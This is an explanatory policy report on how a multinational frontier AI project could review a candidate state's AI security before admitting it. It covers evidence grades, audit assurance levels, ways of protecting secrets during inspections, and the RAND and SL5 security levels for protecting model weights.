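# What a pre-admission review of a state's frontier AI security could actually verify

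## What the review is for and what counts as verified

A joint project is a frontier AI laboratory or programme that several states own and run together, where "frontier" means at or near the most capable general-purpose AI of the day. A state that has applied to join is a candidate. Before the members vote on its entry, they can send technical experts to examine its AI security. The members use this pre-admission review to learn whether the candidate would protect what they are about to share with it. The experts look at how the candidate guards its models, how many AI chips (processors specialised for training or running AI) it holds and where, whether it enforces its export controls on those chips, how it vets people with access to secrets, and whether it reports incidents.

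Many people advocate joint AI projects, but they disagree about who the partners should be. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue for a partnership of "bridge powers", states with real talent and computing capacity, but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. Public AI (2025) proposes a similar public-private laboratory, presented as an "Airbus for AI". *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, discusses how to design such a laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China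 AI Lab*, want the two rivals to back a laboratory together.

The review depends on who the partners are. Allies mostly have to worry that a third party will steal from a careless member. In a US-Chinese laboratory, each side would also have to consider that the other might be deliberately deceiving it, which takes much stronger methods to detect.

As of November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues knew of no direct precedent for multinational frontier AI development. They draw on CERN, Airbus and the fusion reactor project ITER for ideas about funding and governance, but say fairly little about members' security. In their proposal, participation could range from founding member to research partner, taking national security risks into account, and any agreement would have to protect the intellectual property that members bring. The partnership should rely as little as possible on computing capacity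 that non-members host or foreigners own, because a foreign provider could insert vulnerabilities or cut off access. This outside threat is the one they describe most fully. They propose no security test for members and no admission procedure, so a review has to borrow its methods, chiefly from audits of AI companies and arms control verification.

### What members would share

In the plan of Abecassis and colleagues members pool computing infrastructure, researchers and data. They also share research findings and the industrial secrets that the project produces. What happens to the finished models is open: the founding members could license them, run them centrally and give members access, release them publicly, or mix these. (If they chose public release, much of the reason for guarding the finished models would fall away.)

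These assets differ in how easily their owner can notice or reverse a theft. A stolen chip leaves a gap in a rack that its owner can notice. Model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's capabilities, are a file, so a thief can copy them and run the model while the owner still has the original. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, adds that the thief can run the model without the safeguards that surround the public product. Leaked research secrets are just as hard to take back. Frontier developers protect their methods mainly by secrecy and seldom by patent, so a leaked method usually has no other protection.

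If every member holds a copy of the weights, a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten members each have an independent 2% chance of losing their copy in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Adding an eleventh member with an independent 20% chance raises it to 1 − (0.98¹⁰ × 0.80), or about 35%. That one admission nearly doubles the risk for everybody, and even if the other ten cut their risk to zero, 20% would remain. The calculation also leaves out that a capable thief would target the weakest member.

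This calculation holds only if the newcomer gets a copy of the model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes handing over a finished model from giving access through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on someone else's machines. A state that receives the model has to protect it with verifiable controls on personnel, data centres and institutional computer systems. A state with API access may have to show only that it prevents resale and misuse. Members could therefore admit a weak candidate with API access only, and keep the full review for candidates that would hold weights or research secrets.

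### Who is applying, and who owns what reviewers inspect

Reviewers can examine defences in use when a state hosts a frontier developer, because the developer already has weights worth stealing and staff who handle them. A state with data centres but no frontier developer can show reviewers its buildings, chips and operators, but it may never have guarded a frontier model, so its evidence that it could will be mostly plans. Its custody of the hardware still matters, since Harack and colleagues warn that physical access might let a state bypass confidential computing, a chip feature that hides data from whoever operates the machine.

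A candidate that contributes only money has the least to inspect. If it wants API access in return, a light check may be enough. If it wants model weights, it has to build a facility to store them, and reviewers would do better to visit once it is built.

Most of what reviewers need to see belongs to companies. Brundage and colleagues observe that for-profit firms are the most frequent developers of frontier AI. A candidate government may own neither the weights nor the chips it vouches for, so part of its claim is that it can make a company give reviewers access or fix a weakness, and that the company will comply. Reviewers can read the statutes, but they learn more from finding out whether the government has ever used its powers against its leading developer and, if so, what happened.

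Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international body examines the conduct itself, from indirect verification, in which it works through an intermediary, typically a domestic regulator. They also describe peer certification, in which states send experts to inspect one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do on money laundering. They expect the inspecting side to prefer direct verification, which yields more reliable information, and the inspected side to prefer indirect verification, which lets it protect its most valuable secrets. A pre-admission review probably needs both, because the developer holds the weights and the regulator has to keep the developer compliant after the review ends.

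The examples use a fictional candidate state with one frontier developer, a private company. The company's flagship model takes up 2 terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. The state declares 100,000 AI chips, and 1,500 people have sensitive access. This is a substantial applicant, since the EU's five planned "Gigafactories" are to have upwards of 100,000 chips each, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

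### Four grades of evidence

Reviewers will come back with a great many findings of very unequal strength. Four evidence grades keep them apart.

The grade *observed* applies to facts that reviewers saw or measured themselves. For example, the candidate declares that a hall holds 8,000 chips, and reviewers enter the hall, count the chips and find 8,000.

The grade *tested* applies when someone has tried to make a safeguard fail and recorded the result. For example, a team of authorised attackers might start from an ordinary engineer's account, spend three weeks trying to move a 2-terabyte dummy file out of the developer's network, and record how far they got.

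*Documented* means the fact rests on the candidate's records, which reviewers have sampled and compared with other sources. They draw 150 of the 1,500 personnel files and check the clearance dates against the building's entry logs.

A fact is *trusted* when reviewers accept it on the candidate's word or because they have seen no evidence against it. For example, a developer says that nobody has ever copied its weights without permission, and reviewers have seen no sign that anyone did.

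The grades describe how reviewers know something, so a finding can have a high grade and still show poor security. If the attackers get the file out, that is tested evidence of a poor safeguard. Every finding is also limited by what reviewers checked and when. If they count 8,000 chips in one hall on one day, the other 92,000 are documented at best until somebody visits them, and a test done in March is weaker evidence about the network in September than about the network at the time.

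A conclusion that depends on several facts cannot have a better grade than the weakest of them. For example, "the weights are safe from insiders" may rest on a network test, sampled personnel files, and the developer's word that its list of people with access is complete. The test and the files do not make up for any gaps in that list, so the conclusion is graded as trusted.

Sampling also has limits. If 28 of the 1,500 files were false, a random draw of 150 would still miss all 28 about one time in twenty. If only one were false, the draw would miss it nine times in ten. Those odds are acceptable to an auditor looking for general sloppiness, but not to someone worried about a single spy.

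### Claims that something did not happen

Two of the assurances that members will want most are that nobody has stolen the weights and that there is no hidden cluster of chips. To prove either absence, a candidate would have to rule out every place and every method, including those no one has thought of, whereas it can prove that it has a certain AI capability with one good demonstration. Harack and colleagues note that a state can give a credible account of what a known research team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. Similarly, a state that displays its laws and enforcement cases would still have great trouble showing that it does not secretly act against those laws.

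The same study describes some answers to this from verification practice. Inspectors base their work on declarations, because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete claims that can turn out to be false. They also search for omissions and inconsistencies, using satellite images or intelligence. Finally, they track inputs that exist in a known, finite quantity, since the more of an input a state can account for, the less it can have left for hidden purposes.

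Chips are an input of this sort and weights are not, so the two negative claims differ in how far they can be verified. If sellers' records show 104,000 chips going to the fictional candidate, and reviewers account for the declared 100,000, they have shown that a hidden cluster from this source can hold at most 4,000 chips, though not that no such cluster exists. The members can then decide whether 4,000 chips worry them. This limit depends on the sales records being complete, and Harack and colleagues note that secret chip production would make such an account misleading.

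A review cannot set an upper limit on how many copies of a model's weights have been stolen. Copying leaves the original in place, each copy can be copied again, and a skilled intruder may have altered the logs that might show the theft. Reviewers can test how hard a theft would be now. For the past, they can report as a documented finding that the surviving logs show no theft, but the claim that none took place remains trusted.

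Reviewers can replace a broad claim with a narrower one that they can check. For example, instead of "there is no hidden cluster", they can report that they accounted for 96% of the chips in the sales records. Instead of "no one can steal the weights", they can report that a team with a specified level of skill and access tried for three weeks and failed to remove the file. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the same idea and rank systems by how capable an attacker they can likely withstand. Candidates may find these narrower claims ungenerous, but another team could repeat the work to check them.

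### Which promises other states can check

A joint project would combine several kinds of agreement, some much easier to verify than others. Harack and colleagues rated six examples twice, once assuming that states put the agreement into force at the time of writing and once assuming five years of serious effort first.

| Agreement | Verifiable at the time of writing | After five years of serious effort |
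|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

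The plain "yes" for pooling is encouraging for a joint project. It is based on the experience that a common institution normally gives its member states enough information to see that nobody misuses the pooled resources. The study's example of an institution that did this in an area close to core state interests is the European Coal and Steel Community. The rating does not cover whether a thief can get into a member's own laboratory.

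A project that lets members take weights or research home also transfers knowledge and resources, which the sending state can agree to only if it finds the risk of later misuse tolerable. Harack and colleagues expect that risk to keep limiting such agreements even as verification tools improve. They say the recipient's controls must prevent the knowledge from being passed on without the sender's consent, diverted to forbidden uses at home, or stolen.

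A pre-admission review is most useful for assessing the risk of theft, because the defences already exist and reviewers can test them by attacking them. The other two depend on what the candidate's government will want in the future. For these, reviewers can report the law, the institutions and the government's past conduct, but a new cabinet may change the law and institutions and act differently from its predecessors.

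The "no" for data-centre computation also matters because members may want to check a promise that the candidate's 100,000 chips are not being used for a rival project. One version of the joint project, in which states agree to pursue the riskiest AI only together, depends on knowing this. Counting the chips does not show what they compute. One scheme in the Oxford study would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, to run the checks. The study estimates that this is a few years away, given serious effort. Until then, reviewers can compare a candidate's account of its computing with records but cannot independently confirm all of it.

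### How deep an audit can go

The evidence grades apply to single findings. For an examination as a whole, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how far auditors rely on what the developer tells them. Each level comes with a statement of what it would miss.

| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
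|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks; API access to versions of one system, some non-public information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between stated policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
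| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuous monitoring; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring systems | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous, on the assumption of active deception; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, as far as the monitoring infrastructure can reveal it | Entirely new evasion techniques; compromised hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

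The forecasts for the upper two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible, and they think auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at AAL-4. Money is a small part of the difficulty. They loosely estimate $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the upper levels, while Abecassis and colleagues put a single leading training run in 2025 at about half a billion dollars. The upper levels lack the necessary technology, such as reliable accounting of what every chip has been doing, and an organisation that could carry out such audits.

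Auditors can also fail by looking at the wrong thing, so they have to examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe companies whose public product has good security while the training systems and internal code repositories behind it are comparatively exposed. They also describe audits that clear the flagship model but miss a riskier research model, or a customised version on a customer's premises. For the fictional candidate, a strong result for the main copy of the 2-terabyte model would not show how many other copies exist or who looks after them.

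A review held now should therefore plan for AAL-2 at most. At that level, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A clean result for the fictional candidate would mean that reviewers found no negligence where they looked and that practice there matched policy, but the candidate could still have hidden something. A state is arguably harder to audit than the companies for which the levels were designed, because a government intent on deception could enlist the regulator, the customs service and the police, whom an auditor would normally ask to confirm a company's account.

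How much this matters depends on the partners. For allies who mainly fear carelessness, AAL-2 is about right, since it is good at finding negligence. For cooperation between the United States and China, Brundage and colleagues think that AAL-4 may ultimately be necessary. States have signed important treaties without being able to verify compliance with certainty. Harack and colleagues recall that George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, told Congress in 1988 that absolute verification does not exist, but that the layered procedures of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles were good enough.

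Reviewers can also borrow individual methods from the higher levels, such as short-notice visits to data centres or rewards for whistleblowers who report chips missing from the declaration. These would make lying riskier for the candidate, but they would not raise a review from AAL-2 to AAL-4. The candidate has to agree to these methods first, and it has its own secrets to protect from the reviewers.

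## What reviewers may see and how secrets are protected

To prove that its defences work, a candidate has to show them to foreign reviewers whose governments may then vote against admitting it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls this conflict the "transparency-security tradeoff" and describes it as most acute where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of a country's computers, could reveal other strategic secrets. Reviewers would need both of these facts from a candidate, along with a detailed account of how it guards its models.

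A candidate may fear that a reviewer is also collecting intelligence and might note the make of the firewall, the names of the system administrators and when the guards change. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found the same fear of espionage throughout the history of nuclear inspections. In the talks that led to the first US-Soviet arms limitation agreements, the Soviet Union rejected inspectors for this reason, and the two sides relied on satellites instead. They did not accept inspections until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

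A leaked report could do more harm than a spying reviewer, because it collects in one document what an attacker might need months to find out. If the reviewers' attack team gets a dummy file out of the developer's network, the report will describe the route. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped such risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with input from 39 experts. They note that evaluation results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences, and rate accidental exposure of those results as a high risk. Google supported the work, and the ratings are only indicative. The ratings are for private evaluators, so they probably understate the risk from government reviewers, who may have an intelligence service behind them.

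The members also take risks. If they see too little, or only what the candidate has prepared for them, they may admit a state that will fail to protect their secrets. Their questions can also reveal their intelligence. If reviewers ask to see a particular unmarked warehouse, the candidate may conclude that a member's satellite or informant has noticed it. A laptop that a reviewer takes into a foreign data centre may also pick up malware. The nuclear treaties addressed both sides' suspicions about equipment. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the host typically escorted inspectors throughout, supplied some of their equipment and checked the rest, while inspectors could test their instruments for sabotage.

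### Terms to settle before the visit

Brundage and colleagues recommend a written agreement on what auditors may examine, how they may use and store what they learn, and when access may widen or end. A candidate state's agreement would list the sites and documents reviewers may examine. The access appendix of their auditing paper lists many kinds of access, including records of computing use, approval emails, board minutes, reports of earlier audits, staff interviews, and walkthroughs in which auditors follow a process from start to finish.

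Reviewers can assess security without access to the weights, the most valuable item. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and write access as the riskiest kind of access overall. Reviewers need neither to test whether a 2-terabyte file can be moved out of the building, because they can use a dummy file.

A list that is too short can defeat the review, though. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme went on in adjacent buildings. Reviewers of the fictional candidate would therefore want the right to enter neighbouring buildings and to follow network connections out of the declared halls. The candidate may find this easier to accept if the members open their own sites to the same review. Nuclear-weapon states similarly volunteered their commercial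 nuclear plants for IAEA inspection. According to Baker, this was reportedly critical in easing other states' fear of commercial disadvantage.

The two sides also have to agree on how much notice reviewers must give. IAEA inspections come with at least 24 hours' notice, partly because the host needs time to arrange access to its buildings. A candidate's staff could hardly remove 8,000 installed chips from a hall overnight, so a day's notice may be short enough for a reliable hardware count. But an administrator can delete a log or close a forgotten account in minutes. For logs and account lists, reviewers would do better to compare the live system with backups from before the candidate applied, although a determined government could alter the backups too.

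Only a few reviewers need to see the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues borrow a model from company mergers, in which a "clean team" studies confidential information and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In a review, three cleared people might read the log of a past break-in and tell their colleagues only whether it supports the candidate's account. Fewer people could then leak the log, but the other reviewers and their governments would have to trust the three. Export control law may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some material.

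The candidate could go further and show each reviewer a different part of the system, so that none of them sees all of it. The reviewers may then miss faults that appear only when someone compares two parts. For example, if one reviewer reads the list of staff who have left and another reads the list of active accounts, neither would notice a name that is on both.

Most documents can stay in the building, where reviewers can read them in a reading room on devices that the candidate monitors. Hurel and colleagues list controls that would suit such a room: systems that block data export, a log of every session, hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically. They also give examples of trusted access going wrong. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full weights ended up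 on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of a trusted third-party chatbot and used them to take large volumes of customer data.

A reading room keeps the papers on site, but a trained reader can still remember a name or the gist of a network plan. A reading room also makes the reviewers' own work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, which is difficult if the candidate holds all the evidence and might alter it. The reviewers could leave a copy of the evidence on site in a container that both sides have sealed. The IAEA already uses tamper-indicating containers for nuclear material.

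For company audits, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and a lightly redacted version to other employees and relevant government bodies. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. In a review of a state, the full text might stay with the candidate and the review team, while members receive every conclusion with its evidence grade. Members could read the technical annex, including the route the attackers took, only in a reading room. The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies, as it does with shared weights. A leak also does less damage if the candidate has repaired the faults before the report circulates.

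The agreement must cover what happens if the members reject the candidate. The candidate would then get nothing from the project, while a group of foreign states would know its weak points. It can ask them to destroy their copies, close the reviewers' accounts and promise not to use what they learned for espionage. Hurel and colleagues include data destruction and termination procedures among their controls for private evaluators. But nobody can verify that every copy is gone, so the candidate has to take the promise on trust. This is a good reason to keep the details on site from the start. The candidate should still keep the full report, because it needs the findings to repair its defences and may apply again.

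### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

In managed access, the host covers whatever is sensitive and lets inspectors establish one agreed fact. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front end of a missile and put a soft cover over the objects inside, so inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. Baker also describes three missile assembly sites where American and Soviet monitors saw even less. They lived outside the perimeter, never entered the plants, and checked only departing objects large enough to hold a banned missile.

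The fictional candidate could use the same method in its data centres. Reviewers might count machines while cloth hides the labels and cabling, or try the door of the room that holds the weights while the screens inside are dark. This works well for checking simple physical facts and reveals little else. However, reviewers would have to trust the candidate about what is under the cloth, since 8,000 covered boxes may not hold 8,000 chips. IAEA inspectors use weight sensors and radiation detectors to catch dummy items. Reviewers could check for them by picking a few machines at random and asking the candidate to open them.

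Managed access helps less with software. Whether a firewall blocks a 2-terabyte transfer depends on its settings, so a candidate that hides the settings also hides the evidence reviewers need. The reviewers can still try to push a file through, but if they fail, they learn little about the routes they didn't try.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres, which the parties build and physically secure together, for records that neither side will show the other. Suppose the members want to know whether any of the candidate's 1,500 people with sensitive access are on the members' lists of suspected agents. The candidate will not hand over the names, because they would show whom to target for recruitment, and the members will not say whom they suspect. Both sides could load their lists into a machine that each has inspected, run a program that each has read, and take away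 only the number of matches.

Confidential computing allows much the same procedure on recent chips without a special building, but the Board warns that it is unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. Joint guards would make physical tampering harder. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have run one small trial of this kind of evaluation, which protects each side's material from the other. The trial used secure enclaves on Nvidia chips, so far only with small systems outside production.

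Even a perfectly secure centre would have limits. If a member loads a list with a single name, the answer reveals whether that person works for the candidate, so the program has to restrict what each side can ask. The centre also cannot show that the candidate's list is complete. If the real weights were copied there for a test, the candidate would have one more copy to guard. The scheme in which Harack and colleagues would use such a centre is still a few years away, so early candidates will probably have to do without one.

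### What developers already let outsiders see

A developer in a candidate state may already be used to outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators could see daily habits that a visiting team would miss. But the pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on what the companies let the evaluators see and report.

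Governments have also begun to compel disclosure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to send developers of general-purpose AI models binding requests for information. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for such models commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define what access is appropriate. In the United States, Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

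None of these arrangements gives a joint project's reviewers a right of entry, which the candidate's government would have to secure by contract or law. But reviewers can treat the resulting audit reports and developers' answers to official requests as documented evidence, and compare them with what they hear on site. A developer that has given an evaluator some kind of access would also find it hard to argue that the same kind of access is technically impossible for the reviewers, though it may object that they work for foreign governments.

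### How to grade a refusal

A candidate may refuse to open a hall for reasons that have nothing to do with weak security. The hall may serve its armed forces, hold an ally's secrets, or contain customer data that privacy law protects. The IAEA's stronger inspection agreements, known as Additional Protocols, allow for such cases. A state that cannot give access to a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. Penalizing every refusal would also favor states that show anything to anybody, and members should be especially reluctant to share their secrets with those states.

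But the candidate is asking for access to other states' secrets. If refusing has no consequences, a candidate with a badly defended network has an incentive to declare the network a military secret. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes should be arbitrated fairly. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of a violation, and it has treated a refused investigation as a ground for reporting. Baker adds that in practice the agency seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

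Reviewers can take both arguments seriously if they grade the evidence separately from the refusal. Even an excellent reason for refusing access is not evidence of how good the security is, so reviewers grade the claim on the remaining evidence. Whether the refusal also counts against the candidate depends on why it refused and what it offers instead.

| What the candidate does | Grade of the claim | Does the refusal count against it? |
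|---|---|---|
| Bars the members' attack team, but admits an equally skilled team from a neutral state with the same access | Tested | No |
| Keeps a hall closed for military reasons, but lets reviewers compare its delivery and maintenance records with the sellers' | Documented | No |
| Keeps the hall closed for a reason that reviewers accept, and offers nothing else | Trusted | No |
| Keeps the hall closed and gives no adequate reason | Trusted | Yes, and the report says so |

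The members can still decide that a claim taken on trust is not good enough. If they require tested evidence that the weights cannot leave the building, a candidate that refuses the test has not met the requirement, even if it has a good reason. The members also need to know what the review left out. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors list every exclusion in the report, including denied access, with the reason for each.

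The candidate should name its closed areas before the reviewers draw any samples. If 28 of the 1,500 personnel files are false, a draw of 150 will contain about three of them on average. A candidate that may withhold files after seeing the draw can withhold just those three, and the reviewers will find nothing false in the other 147.

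## Checking the security of model weights

When a candidate says its model weights are safe, reviewers have to ask which attackers they are safe from. A locked server room keeps out a burglar, but not an engineer with a valid password or an intelligence agency that tampered with the equipment before delivery. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a scale for answering this question and lists the defences that each level would probably require.

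### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND began by listing 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, based on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI developers. Some are mundane, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, cracking a password or finding a forgotten copy on a weaker server. Others, such as seizing the building by force, usually require a state's resources. The experts also estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

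Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them; software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems; a penetration test by outsiders |
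| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage sites; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them directly; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

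RAND says a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The fictional candidate has 1,500 people with sensitive access, so a result below SL3 would leave a large risk unaddressed.

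A good defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. RAND considers five settings in which a developer may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access through an API, and installation on a customer's premises. If the candidate's developer protects its main copy to SL4 and a research copy to SL1, a thief will take the research copy.

Reviewers should take RAND's cautions about the scheme seriously. RAND offers the lists as guidance for security teams and calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In 2024 it also considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

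The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others believed that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed more readily on which measures to list than on which ones contribute most to security.

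A reviewer can therefore use the lists to look for gaps, such as the lack of a hardware limit on outgoing data, but cannot conclude that a developer has reached SL4 just because it has every measure listed. That conclusion depends on a judgement about the world's best intelligence agencies, on which RAND's own experts were split.

RAND generally assumes that the state trying to steal the weights is foreign, so the scheme mostly leaves out the developer's own government. RAND does warn that developers will have a much harder time where intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. In a pre-admission review, the state using that power may be the candidate. A government that can order the developer to hand over a copy of the weights doesn't have to break in, and a red-team test cannot show whether it would give such an order.

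### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since begun to turn SL5 into a specification. It brought together about 100 specialists from AI developers, government security and data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as a preliminary draft in March 2026, and the web edition, updated on 4 June, has 43 security controls. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker resembling an organisation of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation.

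The developer would do its training, research and internal deployment on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves", separate groups of machines that run only software the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could not write and run code there on the spot, so they, or the AI models that help them, would run most experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Each enclave would stay in one building and have no direct network connection to other enclaves.

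Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. They suggest keeping the output small, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Staff would carry encrypted drives between buildings to move anything too large for the connection.

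The rooms would follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. They would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices. Shielding would block the radio signals that computers give off, which an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct data. People would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval. Only staff in the highest of five sensitivity tiers could enter without an escort.

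The draft covers only the parts of SL5 that need years of preparation, such as buildings and special hardware, with the aim of letting developers switch to SL5 in 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether encryption can protect long-distance connections from the strongest states, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips also fall short. The security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attack.

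A candidate state has some advantages over a company. It can pass a vetting law, and Thiergart and colleagues think vetting may be inadequate without government involvement. It can also supply government-grade encryption, which they say may be preferable to the commercial equipment their draft requires. But it cannot speed up construction much. If the fictional candidate keeps its weights in ordinary commercial data centres today, reviewers can grade its building plans as documented, but the shielded rooms may be years away.

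A state that only wants to run finished models may be able to secure their weights sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site with one-way data links and strictly separated systems. Developers could build such a site now from proven technology, according to the paper, which recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Methods for securing the full range of a developer's work are at an earlier stage. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, an AI safety research programme.

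### Which measures reviewers can verify

RAND's lists and the SL5 draft together contain well over a hundred measures. The last column gives the best grade that a review lasting a few months could normally reach for each of the thirteen claims below.

| Claim | Where the measure comes from | What reviewers can do | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route to the machines has two locked doors or guarded checkpoints | SL3 | Walk every route, including the loading bay | Observed |
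| The rooms are shielded and contain no wireless devices | SL5 draft | Inspect the walls and measure radio signals outside | Observed |
| Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data | SL4, SL5 draft | Inspect the device and time a transfer | Observed |
| Guards reach an open storage area within five minutes of an alarm | SL5 draft | Set off an alarm without warning the guards | Tested |
| Nobody can enter the weight room alone | SL5 draft | Send one authorised person to the door | Tested |
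| Staff can use the weights but cannot copy them | SL3 | Give attackers a researcher's account and a dummy model | Tested |
| Staff resist fraudulent emails | SL2 | Send some | Tested |
| The developer installs security updates on time | SL1 to SL3 | Compare release dates with installation records | Documented |
| The log shows everyone who opened the weights | SL1 to SL4 | Compare a sample with door records and work schedules | Documented |
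| The developer knows where all copies of the weights are | SL2, SL3 | Search part of the network and compare the result with storage records | Documented |
| Suppliers meet the developer's own security standards | SL2, SL3 | Read the assessments and visit a few suppliers | Documented |
| Nobody tampered with the chips before delivery | SL5 draft | X-ray a sample; rely on the manufacturer for the rest | Trusted |
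| Nobody has ever stolen the weights | None | Read the surviving logs | Trusted |

A high grade of evidence often covers less than the candidate would like. Reviewers can test whether a door refuses a single badge, but they have only the entry records and the cameras to show whether the night shift props it open. Similarly, they can scan a hundred machines and find them all up to date, but the developer may have updated them the week before. The records for the past year are a weaker grade of evidence, but they are more useful here because they show how long known flaws normally go unfixed.

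Logs are reliable evidence only if they are protected from tampering. RAND recommends that developers store them where nobody can edit past entries at SL2, and protect them with hardware at SL4. Reviewers can test this protection by asking an administrator to delete a harmless entry. If the administrator succeeds, an intruder with the same powers could have deleted others, and reviewers should put less weight on every finding that depends on the log.

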